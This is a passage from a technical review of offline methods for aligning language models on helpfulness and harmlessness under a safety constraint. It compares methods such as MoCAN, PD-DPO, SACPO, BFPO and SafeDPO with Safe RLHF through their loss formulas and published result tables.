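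C-DPO has to train a model to find out whether λ was right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculate λ first and then train once. Their constraint requires the new model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin $b$. If $g$ is the safety score (cost with the sign reversed), the surplus for one response is

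$$h(x,y)=g(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]-b$$

and its average under the new policy must be at least zero.

For any fixed λ, the best policy has the exact form given earlier for C-DPO. Substituting that policy back into the Lagrangian makes most of the terms cancel and leaves a function of λ alone, called the dual function:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\,h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

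The inner average is the term $Z(x)$ that DPO avoids computing. Huang and colleagues estimate it by drawing 128 responses per prompt from the reference model for 1,000 prompts and scoring them all. They then search for the λ that minimizes $D$. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Its slope at any λ is the average surplus under the best policy for that λ. If the slope is positive, the policy is safer than required and λ can come down.

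An example with invented numbers shows how a developer can predict the effect of training from stored responses. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt half the time with a harmful answer, which has reward 2 and safety −1, and half the time with a refusal, which has reward 1 and safety 1. Its average safety is 0. At λ = 0.6, the combined scores are 1.4 for the harmful answer and 1.6 for the refusal. With β = 0.1, this gap of 0.2 makes the refusal $e^{2}$, or 7.4, times as likely as the harmful answer, so the best policy refuses 88% of the time and has an average safety of 0.76. At λ = 0.5, the two scores are equal and average safety stays at 0. A developer who wants a margin of 0.76 can therefore choose λ = 0.6 before training a model.

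MoCAN, the version with explicit reward and cost models, then relabels response pairs by $r+\lambda g$ and runs DPO once. It samples the labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the step that Liu and colleagues simplified. Huang and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used the version 1.0 reward and cost models. To test the predictions, they trained models at eight values of λ and measured the safety of two responses to each test prompt.

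| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, one of them right at its edge. In the other two cases, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. This is good evidence that λ can be set in advance, at least as measured by the one cost model used both to help choose λ and to evaluate the result. This part of the experiment has no online baseline, so it provides no evidence about Safe RLHF.

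With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ came out too large, especially for demanding margins, though this error at least makes the model more cautious. The small β probably explains the overestimate. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the estimate can depend on one or two of the best responses to each prompt, which a small sample is likely to miss. About 600 prompts were enough for reasonably large margins.

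PeCAN does not use explicit scoring models. Huang and colleagues first train two ordinary DPO models, one on the helpfulness labels and one on the safety labels. They score a response with each model by the ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. In DPO's theory, the log of this ratio, multiplied by β, equals the reward plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Because the constant is unknown, the method can't set an absolute limit such as a cost of zero. The constant cancels in a comparison with the reference model on the same prompts, which is one reason for using a margin. Huang and colleagues then use the two scores in place of reward and safety to calculate λ, and train the final model with another round of DPO on relabelled pairs.

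### MoCAN and PeCAN against Beaver-v1

The online baseline appears only in the evaluation by GPT-4-turbo. The judge compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, and Huang and colleagues calculated each model's win rate. They tested safety on prompts from the Safe RLHF work and helpfulness on general-purpose prompts from AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. A model that refuses too readily should score lower on the AlpacaEval prompts. However, the two measures aren't fully separate, because the judge's safety instructions begin with a request to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality of the responses".

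Huang and colleagues report that MoCAN achieved the best safety at any given level of helpfulness among the methods they considered, which included Beaver-v1. This comparison is cleaner than C-DPO's in one respect, because both MoCAN and Beaver-v1 started from the released Alpaca-7B. But the paper plots the win rates without tabulating them, so it gives no exact size for the lead. It also sets a series of MoCAN models, trained at different values of λ, against a single finished Beaver model. Safe RLHF at other thresholds might have done better or worse than that one point. (Kim and colleagues later retested both MoCAN and PeCAN over several values of λ.)

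PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to the scores PeCAN learns from. On the test set, the reward and cost models estimated the probability that people would prefer one response over another more accurately than the two DPO models did. This supports keeping explicit scoring models even when an offline method can work without them, although the experiment doesn't show whether better-trained DPO models would close the gap.

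Huang and colleagues also prove that errors in the scoring models cause only limited losses in reward and safety. The proof assumes that the true optimal policy still satisfies the constraint when the imperfect cost model measures it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reasonably objects that this assumption is hard to verify. Checking it would require knowing the optimal policy.

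### Repeating the calculation

Calculating λ only once also assumes that the trained network can reach the ideal policy. If it can't, the λ that suits the ideal policy may be wrong for the network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address this with a method called CAID in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes CAID as a multi-shot extension of Huang and colleagues' one-shot approach, with an analysis of the gap that a limited network introduces. CAID still needs a reward model, a cost model and a language model.

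Predicted and measured safety matched closely in the MoCAN experiment, which suggests that this gap was small. It could be larger with a smaller network or a stricter margin. The Primal-Dual DPO experiments do not include CAID, so they do not show how CAID compares with PD-DPO or an online Safe RLHF model.

### Primal-Dual DPO against Beaver-v3

PD-DPO, short for primal-dual DPO, replaces the reward model with a language model trained by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels, written $\pi_r$ here. It then trains a new policy on the harm labels. The derivation starts from the combined score $r-\lambda c$, solves for the cost, and replaces the unknown reward with the one implied by $\pi_r$. The reference model cancels, and the loss for one pair simplifies to

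$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_s$ is the safer response and $y_h$ the more harmful one. This is the DPO loss on safety labels, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. A larger λ loosens the tie to the helpful model and lets the policy move further towards safety.

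In this form, the loss matches the safety stage of SACPO. The SACPO model in the PD-DPO experiments used β/λ = 0.025, the same value as PD-DPO at β = 0.1 and λ = 4. However, PD-DPO starts its second stage from the SFT model and uses a different learning rate and batch size. These differences are more likely than the loss to explain any case where PD-DPO scores higher than SACPO.

The full algorithm also updates λ by asking people whether the current model's responses are safe. Because this is expensive, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* tests fixed values of λ from 1 to 4 and a variant, PD-DPO-adaLag, that adjusts λ using the unified cost model. The variant has to score new responses from the current policy, so it is less strictly offline than the fixed versions. The experiments train on PKU-SafeRLHF and compare the results with Beaver-v3.

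On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Beaver-v3 ranked ahead of every PD-DPO model, both on the version 1.0 reward and cost models' scores and in GPT-4's evaluation. On the reward and cost models' scores, PD-DPO at λ = 2, 3 and 4 was comparable to P-SACPO and ahead of the other offline baselines, including a rerun of PeCAN. The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance therefore doesn't hold on these prompts once Beaver-v3, the online baseline, is included, as the researchers acknowledge in their discussion of the results.

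GPT-4 also tended to rate the safer models as more helpful, so its scores showed no clear trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The researchers suggest this happened because all the questions were safety-sensitive. GPT-4's agreement with the scoring models still makes the result for Beaver-v3 more convincing, since the two kinds of evaluator are unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, PD-DPO and its adaptive variant outscored all the other models, including Beaver-v3. The researchers scored these answers with the same reward and cost models, so the result measures helpfulness and harm, not truthfulness. Beaver-v3's training included two rounds of red teaming aimed at harmful requests, which should help more on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts than on factual questions. This would explain the reversal from the PKU-SafeRLHF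 results, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The comparison with PD-DPO also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the reason for Beaver-v3's lead. Beaver-v3 had three rounds of fresh labels, while PD-DPO trained on one fixed dataset. C-DPO and MoCAN look better against their online baselines, but those comparisons use Beaver-v1. We can't tell how much of this contrast comes from the extra rounds without a test of one offline method against both Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v3.

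PD-DPO depended little on its helpfulness data at λ = 3 in one ablation, an experiment that varies a single part of the method. Using all of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs gave a reward of 0.14 and a harmlessness score of 10.60. With 1% of them, about 270 pairs, reward fell by 0.83 to −0.69 and harmlessness rose to 12.12. At this λ, the safety labels seem to have most of the influence on the results, and more still when the helpful model is weakly trained.

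The results for PD-DPO-adaLag are harder to accept. The researchers report that after less than an hour of extra training, starting from the λ = 2 model, it was significantly better than P-SACPO, though still worse than Beaver-v3. Yet in their table, at their chosen cost threshold of 1.495, its harmlessness score is −3.05 and its reward is −9.96, both far below the scores for ordinary PD-DPO at λ = 3 on the same test set and with the same scoring models. Raising the threshold to 1.5 increases the reward by 5.71, which is implausibly large for a change of 0.005. The researchers don't explain either discrepancy, so the experiment needs to be rerun before the adaptive variant's reported advantage can count as evidence for offline training.

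## Results for offline methods that train directly on labels

Offline methods can also learn directly from annotators' labels, without reward and cost models. SACPO, BFPO and SafeDPO each build a DPO-style loss from the helpfulness and safety labels. All three research groups report better results than an online baseline, but only the SafeDPO group retrained Safe RLHF from the same starting model.

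### Training for one goal and then the other

SACPO runs two rounds of training, usually on the helpfulness labels first and the safety labels second. This can work because the ideal policy for a combined score splits into factors. If $g$ is the safety score, then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\times\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda\,g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

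The first round aims at the part in brackets, which is the ideal policy for helpfulness alone. The second round supplies the remaining factor, using the same loss as PD-DPO with β/λ in place of β. Wachi and colleagues prove that the two rounds, in either order, have the same optimum as training for both goals at once. The proof depends on the usual KL penalty, because other measures of distance don't split into factors this way.

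The two rounds can use different prompts and different kinds of label. In some runs, Wachi and colleagues replaced DPO in one round with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.

SACPO has no procedure for finding λ. C-DPO updates λ during training, but Wachi and colleagues decided against this because they considered repeated training too slow and scores for a changing language model too noisy. They instead trained separate models at β/λ = 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, these ratios correspond to λ = 10, 4, 2 and 1, so a smaller ratio puts more weight on safety.

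P-SACPO produces further trade-offs between helpfulness and safety without more training. It averages the parameters of the model from the helpfulness round with those of the same model after a strong safety round at β/λ = 0.01. The mixing ratio q is the weight on the safer model.

### Win rates against Beaver-v1

Wachi and colleagues started from the same reproduced Alpaca-7B as Dai and colleagues, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and used the released Beaver models as baselines. GPT-4 scored each model's response side by side with the SFT model's. The safety test used 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF work, and the helpfulness test used 129 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. The researchers used separate prompts for the two tests because, in early experiments, GPT-4 rated some of the safer models as more helpful than the researchers did.

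Wachi and colleagues report these win rates against the SFT model, where 50% means no difference:

| Model | Setting | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | Released model | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels only | β = 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO, safety labels only | β = 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, helpfulness then safety | β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| | β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
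| | β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| | β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO | q = 0.25 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| | q = 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| | q = 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |

P-SACPO at q = 0.75 perhaps has the best balance, leading Beaver-v1 by 16.8 points on helpfulness and 7.6 on harmlessness. The helpfulness lead is probably real, but the harmlessness lead amounts to about six prompts out of 83, and with so few prompts each win rate has a margin of error of up to ten points either way.

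Wachi and colleagues cite standard deviations of 1.5 points or less in nearly every case as statistical support. They got these by having GPT-4 grade each response three times, so the standard deviations measure how consistently GPT-4 grades. They don't measure how much the results would change with other prompts or a retrained model.

The model trained by DPO on safety labels alone, with no helpfulness training and no λ, matched Beaver-v1 on helpfulness and led it by 11.9 points on harmlessness. Beating Beaver-v1 in this test is therefore weak evidence that training in two stages helps, and the safety-only model is a better baseline. Compared with that model, SACPO at β/λ = 0.025 is about as harmless and has a helpfulness win rate 8 points higher, while P-SACPO at q = 0.75 is 15.9 points higher on helpfulness and 4.3 points lower on harmlessness.

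The researchers list 19 SACPO and P-SACPO models, including those trained with KTO and those trained with the stages reversed. Nine of them beat Beaver-v1 on both measures. Picking the best of the nine means choosing λ or q on the test prompts, so its lead over Beaver-v1 would probably shrink on new prompts.

The table of win rates includes only the first Beaver model. Wachi and colleagues also plot Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, and conclude that SACPO does better than Safe RLHF on both measures. The PD-DPO experiments suggest the opposite for risky prompts, since Beaver-v3 ranked ahead of PD-DPO models that were comparable to P-SACPO.

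The P-SACPO results also show that q is not a reliable way to set λ. A weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities would give exactly the ideal policy for an intermediate λ, which would be 2.5 at q = 0.25. P-SACPO instead averages the models' parameters, which doesn't guarantee that result. At q = 0.25 its harmlessness win rate was 54.5%, lower than SACPO's 57.2% at λ = 1. The merged models may still be good, but a developer has to test them to find out how safe they are.

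### Reversing the stages

In theory, the order of the stages makes no difference as long as each goal keeps the same coefficient. Wachi and colleagues changed the coefficients along with the order, using β = 0.1 for the first stage when it trained for helpfulness and β = 0.01 when it trained for safety. Only one pair of their DPO runs has matching coefficients, 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. (The table prints 0.05 for one of these runs, repeating the row above, but the list of settings indicates 0.1.)

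| Order | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then safety | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 67.2% | 80.7% |

The differences of 4.5 and 1.4 points are well within the margin of error, so this pair agrees with the theory.

Another safety-first run used a coefficient of 0.01 in the helpfulness stage. This looser tie to the safety model should have allowed helpfulness to rise, but the helpfulness win rate was 42.8%, worse than the SFT model, and harmlessness fell to 69.6%. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or that DPO may have failed to find it. Overtraining could also explain the result, because a small coefficient lets the model move far from its reference. In the helpfulness-first runs, lowering the coefficient from 0.025 to 0.01 reduced helpfulness by 5.8 points and did not improve harmlessness.

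The choice of loss for each stage mattered more than the order of the stages. When KTO handled the safety stage, harmlessness win rates stayed between 45.4% and 53.0%, so the stage did almost nothing to improve them. When KTO handled helpfulness and DPO handled safety, harmlessness win rates ranged from 67.6% to 85.6%. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training but leave the reason to future work. So far, the results support varying the kind of label only for the helpfulness stage.

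### One loss for both kinds of label

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine the labels in a single round of training. Their method, BFPO, gives each pair a numerical target:

$$t=\tfrac{3}{2}\,s_{\text{more}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{less}}-\alpha$$

Here $s_{\text{more}}$ is 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 if not, and $s_{\text{less}}$ is defined the same way for the less helpful response. The main experiment uses α = 0.5, which gives four possible targets.

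| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive target favours the more helpful response, and a negative target favours the less helpful one. SafeDPO discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe, but BFPO trains on them and favours the less helpful response, on the view that a detailed harmful answer is worse than a vague one.

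The loss for a pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{more}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{more}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{less}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{less}}\mid x)}-\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ plays the role of β. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses widens. This squared loss rises again once the gap passes the target, a feature that BFPO shares with IPO, an earlier variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting.

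Zhang and colleagues prove that BFPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a reward that multiplies a helpfulness term by a safety term. BFPO aims for the same balance as Safe RLHF, but it has no limit on harm and no λ, so it does not solve Safe RLHF's constrained problem.

### BFPO's online baseline

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 general helpfulness examples and 30,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0. To measure harmlessness, they gave the models prompts meant to draw out harmful content and had a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark judge the responses.

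| Method | Training data | AlpacaEval score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Helpfulness | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO | Safety | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO | Both | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO | Both | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| MORL | Both | 10.83 | 64.88% |
| BFPO | Both | 13.33 | 95.24% |

The online baseline is multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which uses PPO. Zhang and colleagues present it as representative of a group of methods that includes Safe RLHF, but it is not the PPO-Lagrangian method that Dai and colleagues ran. One public reward model scored both helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of a separate cost model, and the main text of the BFPO paper mentions no Lagrange multiplier.

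Zhang and colleagues suspect that MORL did poorly because the public reward model's scores for different responses were too close together. If so, the 30-point gap between BFPO and MORL mostly reflects that reward model and provides little evidence about Safe RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the share of harmless responses rose from 39.71% with DPO to 95.24% with BFPO, but IPO had already reached 89.76% on the same mixed data. BFPO also trains on equal numbers of helpfulness and safety examples. When the researchers instead sampled at random from the mixed data and set α to 0, the share of harmless responses fell to 88.76%, slightly below IPO's, while the AlpacaEval score rose to 15.59. BFPO's targets alone therefore seem to have improved helpfulness more than safety in this experiment.

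A second experiment gives the targets more support. Zhang and colleagues took Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO on helpfulness data, and trained it further on about 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. The share of harmless responses rose from 62.94% to 88.79% with BFPO, 74.39% with DPO, 72.82% with IPO and 65.02% with MORL. However, the same HarmBench classifier labelled the training responses and judged the test responses, so part of the gain could come from learning the classifier's errors.

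Zhang and colleagues also compare BFPO with a released Beaver model, which they list as having three rounds of training. BFPO scores 13.33 on AlpacaEval, and Beaver scores 1.00. BFPO averages 77.16% on two harmlessness measures, compared with 71.80% for Beaver. Beaver was trained with Safe RLHF, but it is based on the older LLaMA. Mistral scored 10.99 on AlpacaEval after DPO on helpfulness data alone, so most of the helpfulness gap does not come from BFPO.

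The harmlessness average is hard to interpret too. Half of it comes from tests of whether a model recognizes bias, toxic language and unethical behaviour. All the Mistral models in the table above score between 56% and 60% on these tests, however they were trained, so this half probably depends mainly on the base model. If Beaver scored 48.36% on these tests, its share of harmless responses would equal BFPO's.

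### Safe RLHF retrained from the same SFT model

Kim and colleagues avoided the mismatch in base models by training SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from one SFT model on one dataset. SafeDPO keeps, swaps or discards each helpfulness pair according to its safety labels. When a pair has one safe response $y_s$ and one unsafe response $y_u$, the loss also includes a margin Δ:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u\mid x)}-\Delta\right)$$

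The margin Δ changes how strongly each pair influences the model. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so both log ratios are zero and a pair's influence is proportional to σ(Δ). This factor is 0.5 without a margin and almost exactly 1 with Δ = 10, the value in the main comparison. With Δ = 10, it stays above 0.99 until the implied reward gap between the two responses reaches about 5.4. Pairs of safe responses have no margin, so Δ roughly doubles the initial influence of only the safe-unsafe pairs and keeps it from fading early.

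Kim and colleagues report these results under the unified reward and cost models. Helpfulness is on their normalized scale.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.00 | 45.49% | −0.77 |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 10.00 | 37.59% | −2.23 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 9.08 | 49.75% | −0.20 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 0.52 | 75.69% | 3.14 |
| Safe RLHF, retrained | 4.23 | 88.97% | 3.63 |
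| SACPO, released model | 2.80 | 89.60% | 4.34 |
| P-SACPO, released model | 3.88 | 85.46% | 4.16 |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87% | 5.97 |

SafeDPO scores best on all three measures among the methods designed to balance helpfulness and safety. It beats Safe RLHF by 7.9 points on harmless ratio, but the two are nearly equal on helpfulness once the scores are converted back to raw reward.

DPO-SAFEBETTER helps explain why SafeDPO is so much safer than ordinary DPO. It removes every pair whose more helpful response is unsafe, including the pairs that SafeDPO would swap. Its harmless ratio was just under 50%, and only 62.13% when Kim and colleagues added a margin of 10. The swapped pairs must therefore account for most of the remaining difference. These pairs rank a safe answer above a helpful but harmful one, the choice a model faces when a user makes a dangerous request.

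### Where SACPO and P-SACPO rank

P-SACPO does worse than Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmless ratio, and better only on average harmlessness. It gives 28 more unsafe responses out of 798, so its lower average cost must come from safe responses with much lower costs or from milder unsafe ones, but we can't tell which from the averages. A developer would prefer P-SACPO if the limit is on average cost, and Safe RLHF if it is on the share of unsafe responses.

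P-SACPO at q = 0.75 was much more helpful than Beaver-v1 in Wachi and colleagues' own test, but slightly less helpful than the retrained Safe RLHF model in Kim and colleagues' test. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differed substantially. Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on ordinary requests with GPT-4 as the judge, while Kim and colleagues used the risky prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and scored the responses with the unified reward model. The Safe RLHF models also had different starting points.

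The released SACPO and P-SACPO models lack the fine-tuning that SafeDPO and Safe RLHF shared, and their training settings differ. Wachi and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00002, 20 times the rate Kim and colleagues used for SafeDPO and their DPO models. SafeDPO's lead over the two SACPO models could come from the loss, the starting model or these settings. A controlled test would run both stages of SACPO from the shared SFT model and tune the learning rate for each method.

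### The 81 prompts that separate SafeDPO from Safe RLHF

Models trained with SafeDPO and Safe RLHF answered the same 798 prompts, and Kim and colleagues report how often the unified cost model classified the answers in each pair as safe or unsafe.

| | Safe RLHF safe | Safe RLHF unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO safe | 701 | 72 |
| SafeDPO unsafe | 9 | 16 |

Both models were safe on 701 prompts and both failed on 16, so these prompts don't help to rank them. On the remaining 81, SafeDPO alone was safe on 72 and Safe RLHF alone on 9. If the prompts are independent and the two models were equally likely to be the safe one, the chance of a split at least this uneven is less than one in a trillion. Under the same independence assumption, the 95% interval for the difference in harmless ratio runs from about 5.8 to 10.0 points.

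This is strong evidence that, on similar prompts, one trained SafeDPO model gives fewer unsafe responses than one trained Safe RLHF model, as measured by the unified cost model. Luck in the choice of test prompts can't plausibly explain the gap.

The calculation treats both models as fixed, so it leaves out variation from retraining. When Kim and colleagues trained with three random seeds, Safe RLHF's results varied much more than SafeDPO's. The calculation also treats the cost model's classifications as correct, but both GPT-4 and human annotators found a smaller gap.

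Safe RLHF's reduced batch size of 8 could also have contributed. Smaller batches generally add noise to PPO's updates and to the estimates of average cost used to adjust λ. This could have made the final model better or worse, and the size of the effect is unknown because Kim and colleagues report no run with a larger batch.

The two methods also have different goals, since Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. A stricter threshold might have raised Safe RLHF's harmless ratio, but it would probably have made the model less helpful. Since SafeDPO is already slightly ahead on helpfulness, a stricter threshold alone would be unlikely to close the gap on these prompts. However, SafeDPO's strictness also led it to refuse more harmless requests than Safe RLHF on XSTest.

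### From 1.5 to 13 billion parameters

Kim and colleagues also applied SafeDPO to models of other sizes, with the same training settings and the unified models as evaluators.

| Base model | Parameters | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 4.40 | 96.38% | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 4.43 | 95.50% | 6.07 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 4.86 | 97.24% | 5.92 |
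| Llama 3 | 8B | 4.29 | 97.88% | 6.44 |
| Llama 2 | 13B | 7.60 | 97.00% | 5.57 |

SafeDPO's harmless ratio stays between 95.50% and 97.88% across three model families, with no clear trend by size. This is good evidence that its safety result does not depend on one particular base model or on settings tuned for that model. The 7B harmless ratio differs slightly from the one in the main table, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

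The helpfulness scores are harder to compare. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they normalized all the scores using the 7B SFT and DPO-HELPFUL models or trained a new pair at each size. If they used the 7B pair, the 13B model's score of 7.60 means a large gain in reward. If they trained a new pair at each size, it means only that the 13B model kept more of the gain that helpfulness training offers. The 13B model also has the lowest average harmlessness of the five, although its harmless ratio is typical.

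All five rows are for SafeDPO models. Kim and colleagues trained Safe RLHF only at 7B, so their experiments don't show how SafeDPO's lead would change with model size.

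## Results from groups that proposed neither kind of method

SafeDPO's developers ran the experiment in which it gave fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF. The published comparisons for C-DPO, MoCAN, PD-DPO, SACPO and BFPO also come from those methods' developers. Two other groups have trained both Safe RLHF and an offline method as baselines for other work. In both cases Safe RLHF did better on safety or on the overall trade-off, so neither group found the same ranking as the SafeDPO experiment.

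### Baselines for preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, applied Safe RLHF and BFPO to three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their own method uses DPO to train four models, which are helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and subtracting the harmful model's from the harmless model's gives one for harmlessness. Adding both vectors to the SFT model produces the final model. The training is offline, but it sets no limit on harm.

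They also included a simple baseline called DPO-safe-first, which uses the helpfulness label when both responses in a pair are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise. SafeDPO relabels pairs in nearly the same way, but it discards pairs with two unsafe responses and can add a margin. The experiment is therefore also an outside test of a method close to SafeDPO with no margin.

All the models were supervised fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data and then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The unified reward and cost models scored responses to prompts from that dataset's test split. GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 10 on two wider sets of 900 prompts, one for each goal, with a standard answer for comparison. Under its instructions, a harmful response can still be helpful and a harmless one can be unhelpful.

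| Base model | Method | Helpfulness, unified | Harmlessness, unified | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| | BFPO | 1.01 | −1.58 | 5.24 | 5.66 |
| | DPO-safe-first | 0.89 | −0.17 | 5.34 | 6.37 |
| | Preference vectors | 1.39 | 3.59 | 5.64 | 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| | BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 5.42 | 5.94 |
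| | DPO-safe-first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 5.60 | 6.53 |
| | Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 |
| | BFPO | 0.45 | −1.52 | 4.73 | 5.89 |
| | DPO-safe-first | 0.38 | −0.47 | 4.90 | 6.31 |
| | Preference vectors | 1.34 | 2.47 | 4.97 | 7.36 |

Safe RLHF produced more harmless models than BFPO and DPO-safe-first on every base model, by large margins of at least 2.1 points in average cost and 1.1 points on GPT-4o's scale. Average cost is biased towards Safe RLHF, because the method's training constraint limits that cost, but GPT-4o's scores don't share this bias. Google's Perspective API, which rates toxic language, slightly favoured BFPO on the two Llama models. This is weak evidence, because a response can give clear instructions for a crime without using offensive words.

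The helpfulness results depend on the base model. Safe RLHF and BFPO are about equal on the 3B Llama model. On the 8B model, Safe RLHF leads by 0.84 in raw reward, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. On Mistral, it trails by 4.13 and would almost never win. Reward Soup, another PPO-based baseline, also had a poor reward on Mistral, at −1.81. It trains one model for each goal and averages their parameters, with no cost constraint or multiplier, so the poor results on Mistral are more likely due to unsuitable PPO settings than to Safe RLHF's constraint or multiplier.

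In a blind test, student volunteers ranked four models' responses to questions from the two wider prompt sets, and Liang and colleagues converted the ranks to win rates.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% |

The volunteers agreed with the other evaluators that Safe RLHF is safer than BFPO but found it much less helpful. Their helpfulness ranking matches the Mistral scores and contradicts those for the 8B Llama model. The test used only about 50 questions for each goal. Each win rate averages over three opponents, so the figures don't directly compare Safe RLHF with BFPO.

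### The offline baselines were not quite the originals

BFPO's harmlessness scores are surprisingly low. On Llama-3.2-3B, the SFT model scored −2.27 and BFPO raised this only to −1.58. One possible reason is that Liang and colleagues rewrote BFPO's squared loss in the form of DPO to match their own method. If $h$ is the gap between the two log ratios and $t$ is BFPO's target for the pair, the two losses are

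$$\Big(h-\frac{t}{\tau}\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\tau}{2t}\,h\Big)$$

At the start of training, $h$ is zero, so the pull on a pair is proportional to $t$ in the original loss and to $1/t$ in the rewritten one. The pairs that teach a model to refuse are those that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, and BFPO's usual targets for them are twice as large as for other pairs. The original loss therefore initially pulls twice as hard on these pairs as on others, while the rewritten loss pulls half as hard.

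This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO-safe-first doesn't use the rewritten loss and still had an average cost above zero on all three base models. Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO model scored 5.97 on harmlessness with the same unified cost model, but it used a margin of 10 and started from a model that had already been trained on responses from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. DPO-safe-first had neither advantage, and no one has run it with each one added separately.

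### SafeDPO in another group's hands

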